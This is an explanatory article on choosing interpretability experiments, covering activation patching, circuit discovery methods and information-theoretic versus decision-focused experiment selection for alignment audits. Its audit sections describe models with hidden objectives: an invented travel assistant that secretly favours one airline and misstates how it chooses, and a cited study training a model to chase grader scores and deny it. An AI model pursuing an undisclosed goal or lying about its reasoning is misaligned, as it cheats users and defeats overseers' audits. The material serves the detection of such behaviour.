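# Choosing interpretability experiments for a safety decision or for a full map of the mechanism

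## Circuits, audits and the choice of an experiment

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that takes in text and scores every word that could come next. Its developers design the training process, which sets the billions of numbers (weights) that determine what the network does. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and in most cases nobody knows what it is. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

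In much interpretability work, a researcher changes something inside the network, or feeds it a chosen text, and records the output. There are far more possible experiments than anyone has time to run, and a good choice among them depends on what the results are for. One aim is full mapping, which means learning the whole mechanism, however people later use that knowledge. The other is decision-focused design, which means choosing experiments by how much they should improve one stated decision, such as whether to release the model.

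### Circuits

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (roughly words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, for each token. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP blocks transform the information at each position separately. A circuit is the part of this computation that produces a given behaviour, drawn as components and the connections between them.

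In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The researchers found 26 heads that are mainly responsible for this behavior. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. They also found backup heads, which copy the name only when an experimenter has disabled the heads that normally do so. Backup heads make mapping harder, because a researcher can disable an important component, see almost no change in the model's behavior, and wrongly conclude that the component did little.

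Later maps are much bigger. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw a graph of the model's computation on a single prompt. Even after pruning, the graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A task can also have several circuits that work equally well, so someone who sets out to map "the" circuit may find only one of them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for one simple copying task from five small models. Within a model, the circuits differed in structure, but tests showed no reliable sign that they computed different things.

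### One patching experiment, step by step

The standard tool for finding circuits is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with an example about two landmarks.

1. **Clean run.** The researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The model favours "Paris".
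2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher gives it "The Colosseum is in". The model favours "Rome".
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one component, say one attention head, with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Everything after that point runs as usual.

The measurement is the gap between the model's raw score (logit) for "Paris" and its raw score for "Rome". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The patch score is the share of the lost ground that the patch wins back:

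(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.75

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. The score can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots the clean behaviour, or fall below 0 if it moves the output further away from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scores outside the range as a sign that the component interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the network. The researcher then repeats the patched run for each remaining head.

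A high score is good evidence that this head carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching does not detect components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as those that register that the sentence is in English. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do the job alone, corrupting one has no effect, so the necessity test misses both. The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted, which is another reason one patch seldom settles whether a connection exists. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the landmark's name instead of swapping in another landmark, the peak effect in one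 model was two to five times higher.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching needs something to patch, and single neurons are awkward units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that splits a model's activations into many features, most of them inactive at any time, which people then try to label. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the usual training objective, to minimise

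‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x is the original activation, z the list of features and x̂ the activation rebuilt from them. The first term punishes a poor reconstruction. The second punishes the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily.

The features are labelled afterwards, typically by a language model that compares texts on which a feature is strongly active with texts on which it is not, and proposes what the active ones share, for instance "Arabic text". Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat such a label as a hypothesis, and a weak one until it predicts the feature's activity on new texts, including texts that nearly fit the label. They also warn that an inactive feature does not mean the information is missing, since an SAE can split one concept over several features or let a more specialised feature absorb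 it. So an auditor who finds a feature labelled "deception" inactive cannot conclude from this alone that the model is not representing deception.

### Alignment audits and hidden objectives

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviours. The hardest to find is a hidden objective, a goal that the model pursues but does not disclose when asked.

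In an invented case, a travel company has trained an assistant to recommend flights. During training, the model picked up an unintended goal of selling seats on one airline, Northway. It recommends Northway when fares are close and the cheapest flight when they are far apart. If a customer asks how it chooses, it answers that it looks for the best price. That answer is true of most bookings, so testers may well spend an afternoon talking to the assistant without discovering the goal.

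The company does not know any of this. It has a model and a launch date, and it must release the model, restrict it (for example, by letting it list fares but not recommend one), retrain it, or pay for further investigation and wait. The audit is meant to inform that choice. The target property is the fact that the choice mostly depends on, which here is whether the model has a hidden preference among airlines. The possible mistakes are not equally serious. Releasing a biased assistant cheats customers, while retraining a sound one wastes money and some weeks.

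### Prior, posterior and entropy

An auditor can rarely be certain, so they reason with probabilities. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the experiment, the likelihood is the probability of a given result if the hypothesis is true, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the result.

Say the auditor starts with a 20% probability that the assistant has a hidden preference. The test consists of 500 pairs of booking requests in which the two airlines swap names while fares and times stay put. If the recommendation follows the name too often, the test raises an alarm. Assume that it does so for 80% of models with a preference and for 10% of models without one. After an alarm, the posterior is

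(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

Without an alarm, the same calculation brings the probability down to about 5%.

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before the toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. The auditor's initial 20% corresponds to 0.72 bits. A quiet test lowers the entropy to 0.30 bits. An alarm raises the probability to 67% and the entropy to 0.92 bits, so the auditor is better informed but less sure of the answer. On average, weighting each result by its probability, the experiment reduces entropy by 0.28 bits, which is its expected information gain.

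### Two researchers and the same hundred experiments

Two researchers receive the travel assistant and a list of 100 experiments. Ninety are patches, each testing one possible connection in the part of the model that handles bookings. The other ten, including the name-swapping test, test for an airline preference in various ways. For simplicity, suppose that each patch shows conclusively whether its connection exists, that each connection has a 50% chance of existing, and that none of the connections is relevant to the airline preference.

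The mapper wants to know every connection. Each of the 90 connections is equally likely to be present or absent, so she starts with 90 bits of uncertainty, or about 10²⁷ possible wiring diagrams. Each patch removes one bit. The name-swapping test removes 0.28 bits on average, and even a flawless test for the preference could remove only 0.72. If she has time for thirty experiments, she will run thirty patches and none that test for the airline preference.

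The auditor wants to know whether the company should release the model. One of the patches tests whether a certain attention head carries the word "Lisbon" from the customer's request to the place where the model writes the airport code. The mapper would gladly run this patch, but the auditor would not, because the company would do the same thing whether or not that connection exists. He starts with the name-swapping test, which the mapper never reaches, because the company could reasonably release the assistant if the result were 5% and hold it back if it were 67%. He scores experiments by their value of information, the amount by which each should reduce the expected loss from the decision.

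In practice, the two researchers' lists of experiments would overlap. If the assistant does favour Northway, some set of connections produces that behaviour, and patching one of them would help both researchers. How much their plans differ depends on how many of the connections affect the target property, which neither researcher knows at the start.

### Where the two aims came from

Full mapping grew out of reverse engineering, the practice of taking a finished product apart to work out how it functions. In 2020 Olah and colleagues asked what picture would emerge if people spent thousands of hours "tracing through every neuron and its connections", and they began with a single image-recognition network. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the work into two "not at all easy" steps, correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them.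 Some researchers tied this work to safety early on. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive people. Researchers now disagree about whether to keep aiming for complete understanding or to settle for partial understanding that helps with a definite problem.

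Audits grew out of a worry that a model with a secret motive could pass ordinary safety tests, which mostly check whether a model ever appears to behave badly. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training and to deny doing so. They then gave it to four teams who did not know how it had been trained. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), published the following month, describes this kind of game as a stress test of the assumption that existing auditing techniques can detect misalignment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) call alignment auditing a key challenge for the safe deployment of frontier models, and they have released 56 models with planted behaviours for auditors to practise on.

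## Choosing experiments to map a whole circuit

The mapper in the travel example could add up her bits by hand because every patch was conclusive and every connection had an even chance of existing. Real patches give unclear results, some connections are much more likely than others, and one result can be evidence about many connections at once. Expected information gain applies to these cases too.

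### Expected information gain

Let M be the whole mechanism, x an experiment and y its outcome. In symbols, the expected information gain (EIG) is

EIG(x) = H(M) − E[H(M | y)]

Here H is entropy and E is the average over the possible outcomes. Ideally, full mapping means running the experiment with the highest EIG, updating the probabilities with the result, and scoring the remaining experiments again. The measure comes from Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which applies it to experiments whose object "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

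The experiment x includes every choice that affects the result: which component the researcher patches, on which prompts, with which corruption, and with which measure of the output. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on the task with Mary and John. Swapping names identified a different set of heads than adding noise did, and both methods missed some of the name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues had found by closer inspection.

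Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, equate EIG with the mutual information between M and y, which is symmetric. The average of H(M | y) equals H(M, y) − H(y), where H(M, y) is the entropy of the pair. Substituting gives H(M) + H(y) − H(M, y), and M and y can change places in that expression. So

EIG(x) = H(y) − E[H(y | M)]

This version is often easier to use. The researcher works out how unsure she is of the result, then subtracts how unsure of it she would still be if she knew the mechanism.

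Suppose a patch shows an effect in 90% of cases where the connection exists and in 10% of cases where it does not. Even if the researcher knew whether the connection existed, the result would still have 0.47 bits of entropy. If she gives the connection a 50% chance, the result has 1 bit of entropy, and subtracting the 0.47 leaves 0.53 bits that she can expect to learn about the connection. If she gives it a 10% chance, she expects to see an effect 18% of the time, so the result has 0.68 bits of entropy and she can expect to learn only 0.21. A patch with purely random results, like a coin toss, would also have 1 bit of entropy, but she would learn nothing from it.

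*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives EIG from a forecasting problem. A forecaster publishes probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth. An experiment's EIG is the average amount by which running it improves her score. Full mapping therefore also serves a decision about which forecast to publish, but every difference between mechanisms matters to that decision, even when little else depends on it.

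### Which connections exist, and how strong they are

Researchers usually draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes a hard circuit, in which every edge is either in or out, from a soft circuit, which gives every edge a number. A mapper who wants the soft circuit has to learn the structure S (which edges exist) and the parameters θ (how strong they are). The chain rule splits the information accordingly:

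I(y; S, θ) = I(y; S) + I(y; θ | S)

Here I stands for mutual information. On the right, the structure term comes first and the parameter term follows, averaged over the possible structures.

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to choose scientific experiments. In one example, a drug slows an enzyme either by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. Both explanations may fit the first measurements, but they predict different reaction rates after a large amount of that molecule is added, so adding it helps tell them apart. Other experiments mainly refine the numbers within one explanation.

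The same arithmetic works for a connection inside a network. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the connection is absent, a 25% chance that it is weak and a 25% chance that it is strong. Suppose also that her tests make no errors.

| Test | About structure | About strength | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any effect? | 1.00 bit | 0 | 1.00 bit |
| Is there a large effect? | 0.31 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.81 bits |
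| How large is the effect? | 1.00 bit | 0.50 bits | 1.50 bits |

If she only wanted to know which connections exist, the top and bottom tests would be equally good. Yuh and colleagues found that seeking both kinds of information together worked better than seeking either alone on four simulated benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover subjects such as enzyme kinetics and laws of motion, so the result applies to circuits only by analogy.

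They also point out that their probabilities cover only a pool of candidate equations, so if the true equation is missing, more data will not add it. They therefore have a language model propose new candidates as results come in. A researcher whose graph has attention heads as nodes faces the same problem if the real mechanism runs along directions that several heads share, because patching more whole heads will not add that hypothesis to her list.

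### Probabilities for a computation that is already fixed

A researcher studying a network has all its weights, and the result of every possible patch follows from them by arithmetic, whereas a statistician planning a drug trial cannot look up how the patients will respond. With unlimited computing power and patience, the researcher would start with an entropy of zero and would not need experiments.

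The probabilities therefore describe the uncertainty of an investigator who has the weights but has not worked out what they do. Whether a particular 40-digit number is prime is also a fixed fact, but someone guessing can sensibly say "about 1%", because that is roughly the share of primes among numbers of that size. Rainforth and colleagues likewise treat a result as random before the experiment, even when the process behind it involves no chance, since nobody needs to run an experiment whose result they can already predict.

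The researcher's probabilities can therefore change without any experiment, because she has thought for longer or multiplied two weight matrices together. Calculations on the weights belong on her list of experiments, along with the time and compute they take. She also learns nothing by repeating an experiment exactly, because the same patch on the same prompt gives the same number every time. The 90% and 10% in the example above must then reflect something other than random measurement error, such as variation between prompts or backup heads that hide an effect.

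The simplest prior for a hard circuit gives each edge i its own probability pᵢ of belonging to the circuit and treats the edges as independent. The entropy of the mechanism is then a sum over edges:

H(M) = Σ h(pᵢ)

where h(pᵢ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability pᵢ.

A researcher might start by giving every edge the same probability of being in the circuit, equal to the share of edges that earlier circuits contained. She could then adjust each probability using an estimate of the edge's effect that takes little compute. She also needs the likelihoods, which are how often a patch shows an effect when the edge is in the circuit and when it is not. She could estimate these roughly by patching a circuit that is already fairly well understood.

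The assumption that edges matter independently of one another is convenient but false, because an edge into a head cannot matter if nothing leads from that head to the output. A better prior would assign probabilities first to which heads take part and then to which edges join them, and it would reserve some probability for heads that back each other up.

As of October 2026, no published method appears to set up such a prior for a language model's circuits and choose patches by EIG. The closest in name is *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the information bottleneck principle to find the part of the model that is most informative about a task. EIG instead measures how much a researcher can expect to learn about the mechanism from an experiment.

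### Testing one connection at a time

Existing methods search for something else. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching that researchers had until then done largely by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output:

1. **Start with the whole graph.** The user supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold τ.
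2. **Remove one edge.** ACDC takes an edge that leads into the current node and replaces what passes along it with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. **Compare.** It measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the full model, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. **Keep or drop.** If the removal raises the divergence by less than τ, the edge stays out for good. Otherwise ACDC puts it back.
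5. **Move on.** After the last edge into a node, ACDC turns to nodes further back.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the remaining graph has a divergence of 0.040. An edge is removed if cutting it raises the divergence to 0.043, because the increase of 0.003 is below the threshold, but it stays if cutting it raises the divergence to 0.060.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did less well elsewhere, and its results depended heavily on the corruption, the metric, the threshold and, in one case, the order in which it tested the edges. It also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. The hand-made circuits are themselves an uncertain standard, because the people who drew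 them may have included unnecessary edges and left out important ones.

The count of 68 gives a rough size for the mapping task. If a researcher knew only that the circuit had 68 of 32,000 edges, she would face about 10²¹⁰ possibilities, and picking out one of them takes

log₂ C(32,000, 68) ≈ 697 bits

where C(32,000, 68) is the number of ways to choose 68 edges. The edge-by-edge prior gives nearly the same answer. Each edge has a probability of about 0.2% and an entropy of 0.022 bits, which comes to about 702 bits in all. The small excess arises because this prior leaves the exact number of edges open.

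A yes-or-no experiment yields at most 1 bit, so mapping the circuit would take about 697 of them on average, even if they were perfectly chosen. Testing one edge at a time yields only 0.022 bits per test on average, because the answer is nearly always "no". A clean result from patching about 326 edges together would yield a full bit, because there is a 50% chance that at least one of them belongs to the circuit. In practice, the effects of a helpful edge and a harmful one in the same batch can cancel out.

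The figure of 697 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for one small circuit in one small model. Good prior knowledge would lower it, but the same calculation gives about 6,600 bits for the hand-made circuit for the task with Mary and John, which has 1,041 edges. Neither figure includes the strength of the edges or an explanation of what each component does, which people still have to work out themselves when they use ACDC.

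ACDC looks for a small graph whose predictions are close to the full model's. It doesn't estimate how likely each edge is to matter, so when testing, it gives no priority to uncertain edges over ones that are almost certainly irrelevant.

### Screening with gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component, which is too expensive in a large model. Attribution patching is a shortcut. A single backward pass gives the gradient at every component, meaning how fast the output score would change if the activation there changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the change that a patch would make gives an estimate of the patch's effect. If m is the output score, a the activation and δ the change, then

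exact effect = m(a + δ) − m(a)
estimated effect = ∇m · δ

The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that most of the error comes from a curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the score. If the estimate is 0.40 and the curvature term is −0.30, the true effect is close to 0.10, a quarter of the estimate.

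The two authors found that the curvature arises mainly in the network downstream of the patch and hardly depends on the component itself. Across three model families, the curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

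The remedy starts with the low-compute estimate for every component. It then flags the components whose curvature term is large relative to the estimate (the ratio is 0.75 in the example) and corrects only those. A correction takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

Attribution patching ranks components by estimated effect, but testing a component with a large effect doesn't always yield much information. Once a researcher is sure that a head matters, she learns little about the structure from an exact patch on it. Flagging comes closer to EIG because it directs effort to doubtful estimates, but the two can still rank heads differently. Suppose a head needs an effect above 0.10 to count as part of the circuit. Head A has an estimate of 5 and a curvature term of 4. Its ratio is high, so its estimate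 needs correcting, but it is in the circuit whether its effect is nearer 1 or 9. Head B has an estimate of 0.09 and a curvature term of 0.02. Its ratio is low, but the correction would raise its effect above 0.10, so a researcher mapping the circuit should check B first.

### Training a searcher

ACDC starts a new search for every behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single agent to do the search in GPT-2 small. A gradient method first reduces the 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates. At each step, the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove every edge that leaves one component, or stop. Measuring the effect of removing a whole batch takes only one run of the model.

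The reward depends on how many edges remain and on a faithfulness score f, which is 1 when the circuit's predictions match the full model's and 0 when they are no better than with every edge cut. Each step earns the change in

w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000 and τ is the faithfulness target, here a different quantity from ACDC's threshold. The weight λ is large relative to w, so the agent is in effect looking for the smallest circuit that still meets the target.

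After training on twelve behaviours, the agent found circuits for seven new ones without further training. For choosing the right pronoun for a named person, it kept 628 edges, with a faithfulness of 0.997. The circuit included all seven heads that earlier work had identified, and a short round of extra training reduced it to 390 edges. Khadka acknowledges that a separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less computation.

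The agent gets no reward for learning. Every cut is permanent, so it cannot remove an edge to see what happens and then put it back, as experimenters routinely do. The initial screen also limits the faithfulness the agent can reach, because the agent cannot recover an edge that the screen left out. For some of the training behaviours, all 3,000 candidates together reached a faithfulness of only 0.85.

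### Components that cover for each other

Backup heads distort the results of any method that scores components one at a time. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured this distortion in the circuit for the task with Mary and John. The usual scoring gave the backup heads an effect of 0.74 and the primary heads 0.14, which ranked them in the wrong order. When the researchers held selected downstream components at their original values while patching, so that these components could not compensate, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

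Nobody can test every combination of heads to patch and components to hold fixed, so the researchers' method, JuntaLearner, samples sets of heads. Each head has a score that determines its chance of entering the next sample. JuntaLearner patches the whole set, measures the effect and raises the scores of heads in sets with large effects. It starts with large sets, which can reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together, then moves to smaller ones, which help distinguish the contributions of individual heads. In tests on five tasks and three models of up to 8 billion parameters, removing JuntaLearner's circuits disrupted the target task more than removing circuits found by gradient-based methods. This was true even after Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtracted the damage to other tasks.

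JuntaLearner maximises the average effect of patching a set of heads. Its scores indicate which heads tend to have large effects. They resemble probabilities that a head belongs to the circuit, but they do not measure uncertainty about whether it does.

EIG accounts for backups if the prior allows for them. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that two heads both copy the name and either is enough on its own, and a 50% chance that neither does. Corrupting one head leaves the output unchanged in both cases, so that experiment has an EIG of 0 bits. Corrupting both heads, or restoring one of them in a corrupted run, has an EIG of 1 bit. If her prior treats the heads as independent and leaves out backups, she will assign a positive EIG to corrupting one head and may read the unchanged output as evidence that the head does nothing.

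### One circuit or many

All these calculations assume that there is one right answer for M. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to enumerate every candidate. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour with no error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the number of valid explanations in that work grows dramatically with network size.

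The problem also occurs in real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests on three families of pre-trained models, covering every subset of a chosen group of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In one of its studies, setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

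Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted looked different but seemed to do the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits produced by different but defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable. Both findings can be true, because the first set of circuits came from varying the inputs and the second from varying the method. Differences between methods are more worrying for someone who has to rely on a single published circuit.

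The choice of prompts alone can change which circuit a search finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines EAP-IG, a gradient-based method that Khadka also used for the initial screen. *Certified Circuits* (2026) summarizes the 2025 paper as finding that the circuits change markedly even when researchers paraphrase the prompts. The 2025 paper recommends repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how stable the circuit is.

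A mapper who uses EIG can easily handle equally good circuits that no experiment can tell apart. If there are eight, 3 bits of her uncertainty will never go away, but every experiment scores zero on distinguishing them, so she won't waste time trying. The edge-by-edge prior causes more trouble. It treats the circuits as mutually exclusive, so evidence that one works lowers the probability of edges found only in the others, even though those circuits may work just as well. She can avoid this by defining M as the set of all circuits that pass a stated test, but this makes the hypothesis space much larger.

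### How hard the search can get

Even a unique circuit can be hard to find. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, about 17 million sets of four and more than 10⁴³ sets of any size. If any one of four heads is enough to produce a behavior, corrupting one, two or three of them won't reveal their role. Without a hint from another kind of experiment, the researcher might have to test a large share of the 17 million sets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the formal version of this problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies the search for circuits with provable guarantees.

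The estimate of 697 bits is a lower limit on the answers a mapper needs, and it doesn't measure the work of choosing the questions. Calculating EIG also takes a lot of computation. The formula averages over mechanisms, and within that average the researcher needs a second one to find how probable each outcome is across all mechanisms. Rainforth and colleagues report that, with the standard sampling method, cutting the mean squared error a hundredfold typically takes about a thousand times as much computation. This is much less of a problem in patching, where an outcome can have only a few possible values, such as "effect" and "no effect". But it is still difficult to draw plausible circuits from 10²¹⁰ possibilities.

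They also warn that EIG is only as good as the assumed model of the experiment, and that a rule of thumb can do better when nobody can model the experiment accurately. For patching, an accurate model would have to include how often backup heads hide an effect and how often effects cancel out. Until researchers have measured those rates in the network they are studying, a simple search such as ACDC may be a reasonable choice, even though most of its tests yield very little information.

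## Valuing an experiment by the safety decision it can change

To calculate an experiment's value of information, a researcher first has to write down the decision it could change. She can run ACDC, or calculate an experiment's EIG, without knowing how anyone will use the result.

### Actions, states and losses

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) sets out what such a description needs: a set of actions, a set of mutually exclusive states of the world, a number for how good each action is in each state, and a prior probability for each state. The state must also have a true value that the decision-maker does not yet know. In an audit, two people could agree on everything the travel assistant does and still disagree about whether its leaning towards Northway counts as a hidden objective, so they have to agree on a definition of "hidden objective" before they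 assign probabilities.

Take a developer with a finished model and a 0.10 probability that it has a hidden objective. The developer can release the model or withhold it, with these invented losses:

| | Hidden objective | No hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 0 |
| Withhold | 0 | 5 |

The right action in each column has a loss of 0, so the other number in the column is how much worse the wrong action is. The losses can be in any unit, such as millions of dollars, as long as it is the same throughout. Releasing a model with a hidden objective is 20 times as bad as withholding a clean one.

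If p is the probability of a hidden objective, releasing has an expected loss of 100p and withholding has an expected loss of 5(1 − p). Releasing is better when

100p < 5(1 − p), which means p < 5/105 ≈ 0.048

This is the release threshold. At the prior of 0.10, releasing has an expected loss of 10 and withholding has an expected loss of 4.5, so the developer withholds the model even though it is 90% likely to be clean.

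### What a test is worth

The value of information compares the best the developer can do now with the best they can expect to do after an experiment:

VOI(x) = min_a E[L(a, s)] − E_y[ min_a E[L(a, s) | y] ]

Here x is the experiment, y its result, a the action, s the state and L the loss. The first term is the expected loss of the best action today. The second is the expected loss when the developer picks the best action after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), call the difference between the two terms the expected value of sample information.

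Suppose test B gives a positive result for 80% of models with a hidden objective and for 10% of models without one.

| Result of B | Probability | Posterior | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.17 | 0.47 | Withhold | 2.65 |
| Negative | 0.83 | 0.024 | Release | 2.41 |

The average expected loss is 0.17 × 2.65 + 0.83 × 2.41 = 2.45. Without the test it was 4.5, so B is worth 2.05, and the developer should run it if it costs less than that. Of the remaining 2.45, 2.0 comes from the 2% chance that the model has a hidden objective and B misses it, and 0.45 comes from clean models that B flags by mistake.

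All of the 2.05 comes from the negative result. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information* (1984), measures the value of a single result by using the new probabilities to compare the best action after it with the action the decision-maker would otherwise have taken. After a positive result, the developer withholds the model, as they would have done anyway, so the result is worth 0, even though it moves the probability much further than a negative result does. After a negative result, withholding has an expected loss of 4.88 and releasing has an expected loss of 2.41, so releasing reduces the expected loss by 2.47. Multiplying this by the 0.83 probability of a negative result gives 2.05.

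Comparing the developer's expected loss before and after the result gives the same average, but DeGroot rejects this as a measure of a single result because it can make good evidence look harmful. If the prior were 0.03, the developer would plan to release the model, with an expected loss of 3. A positive result from B would raise the probability to 0.20, and the developer would withhold the model, with an expected loss of about 4. The expected loss is higher than before the test, but the developer is better off for knowing the result, because releasing the model would have an expected loss of about 20 under the new probabilities.

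### The most that any experiment can be worth

A flawless test would tell the developer the true state. The value of perfect information is what such a test would be worth:

VPI = min_a E[L(a, s)] − E_s[ min_a L(a, s) ]

In the base example the second term is 0, because the right action in each state has no loss. The ceiling is therefore 4.5, and B's value is a little under half of that. Ronald Howard illustrated the idea in 1966 with a construction company bidding for a government contract. If a clairvoyant offered to reveal the lowest rival bid, the company should pay at most the amount by which that knowledge would raise its expected profit.

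The ceiling also applies to a full map of the network. A map that showed whether the model had a hidden objective would be worth 4.5 to this decision, whatever else it contained, and a map that didn't show this could be worth nothing. After experiment B, the ceiling for further work is 2.45 on average. DeGroot proves that, for any decision, the expected values of two successive experiments add up to the expected value of doing both, provided the second is valued with the first result already known.

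These figures apply to a developer who updates the probabilities correctly and then picks the best action. Guo and colleagues treat the value of information to such a decision-maker as an upper bound. They recommend measuring how much the information improves people's decisions by giving it to a randomly chosen group of them. The actual improvement can be much smaller than the bound, or negative. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions.

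They also prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both, because that reasoner could work out the explanation unaided. Test B's result follows from the weights, so the test is likewise worth 2.05 only to a developer who has not worked out what the weights do.

### Experiments that cannot change the action

The example also includes ten possible details of the model's circuits, such as whether a certain head carries the name of the destination. Each has an even chance of being true, independently of the others and of the hidden objective. Experiment A shows with certainty whether four of them are true, which is 4 bits of information.

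The probability of a hidden objective stays at 0.10 whatever the result of experiment A. The developer still withholds the model and expects to lose 4.5, so A is worth 0.

The objective and the ten details together make 2,048 hypotheses about the model. These fall into two decision regions, which are sets of hypotheses that share the same best action. The developer should withhold the model under the 1,024 hypotheses in which it has a hidden objective, and release it under the other 1,024. Experiment A rules out all but 128 hypotheses, 64 in each region, yet the regions' probabilities stay at 0.10 and 0.90.

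Some experiments change the probability of a hidden objective but are worth nothing because they can't change the decision. Suppose a strict test gives a positive result for 50% of models with a hidden objective and 1% of models without one. A positive result raises the probability to 0.85, and a negative result lowers it to 0.053, just above the threshold of 0.048. The developer withholds the model either way, so the test is worth 0 on its own, though a second negative result from a similar, independent test could lower the probability enough for release.

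The reason is the same in both cases. If one action is best after every possible result, the second term of the formula is that action's expected loss averaged over the results. The posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, average to the prior (for the strict test, 0.059 × 0.847 + 0.941 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10). So the average loss equals the action's expected loss before the experiment, and the two terms cancel.

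| Experiment | Expected information gain | Value for the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| A (four circuit details) | 4 bits | 0 |
| B | 0.16 bits | 2.05 |
| Strict test | 0.15 bits | 0 |

The mapper runs A first and the auditor runs B first. Making B more accurate would not change the mapper's order, because there are only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the hidden objective. The auditor's order depends on the assumptions that a hidden objective is the only danger that matters and that none of the ten details bears on another danger.

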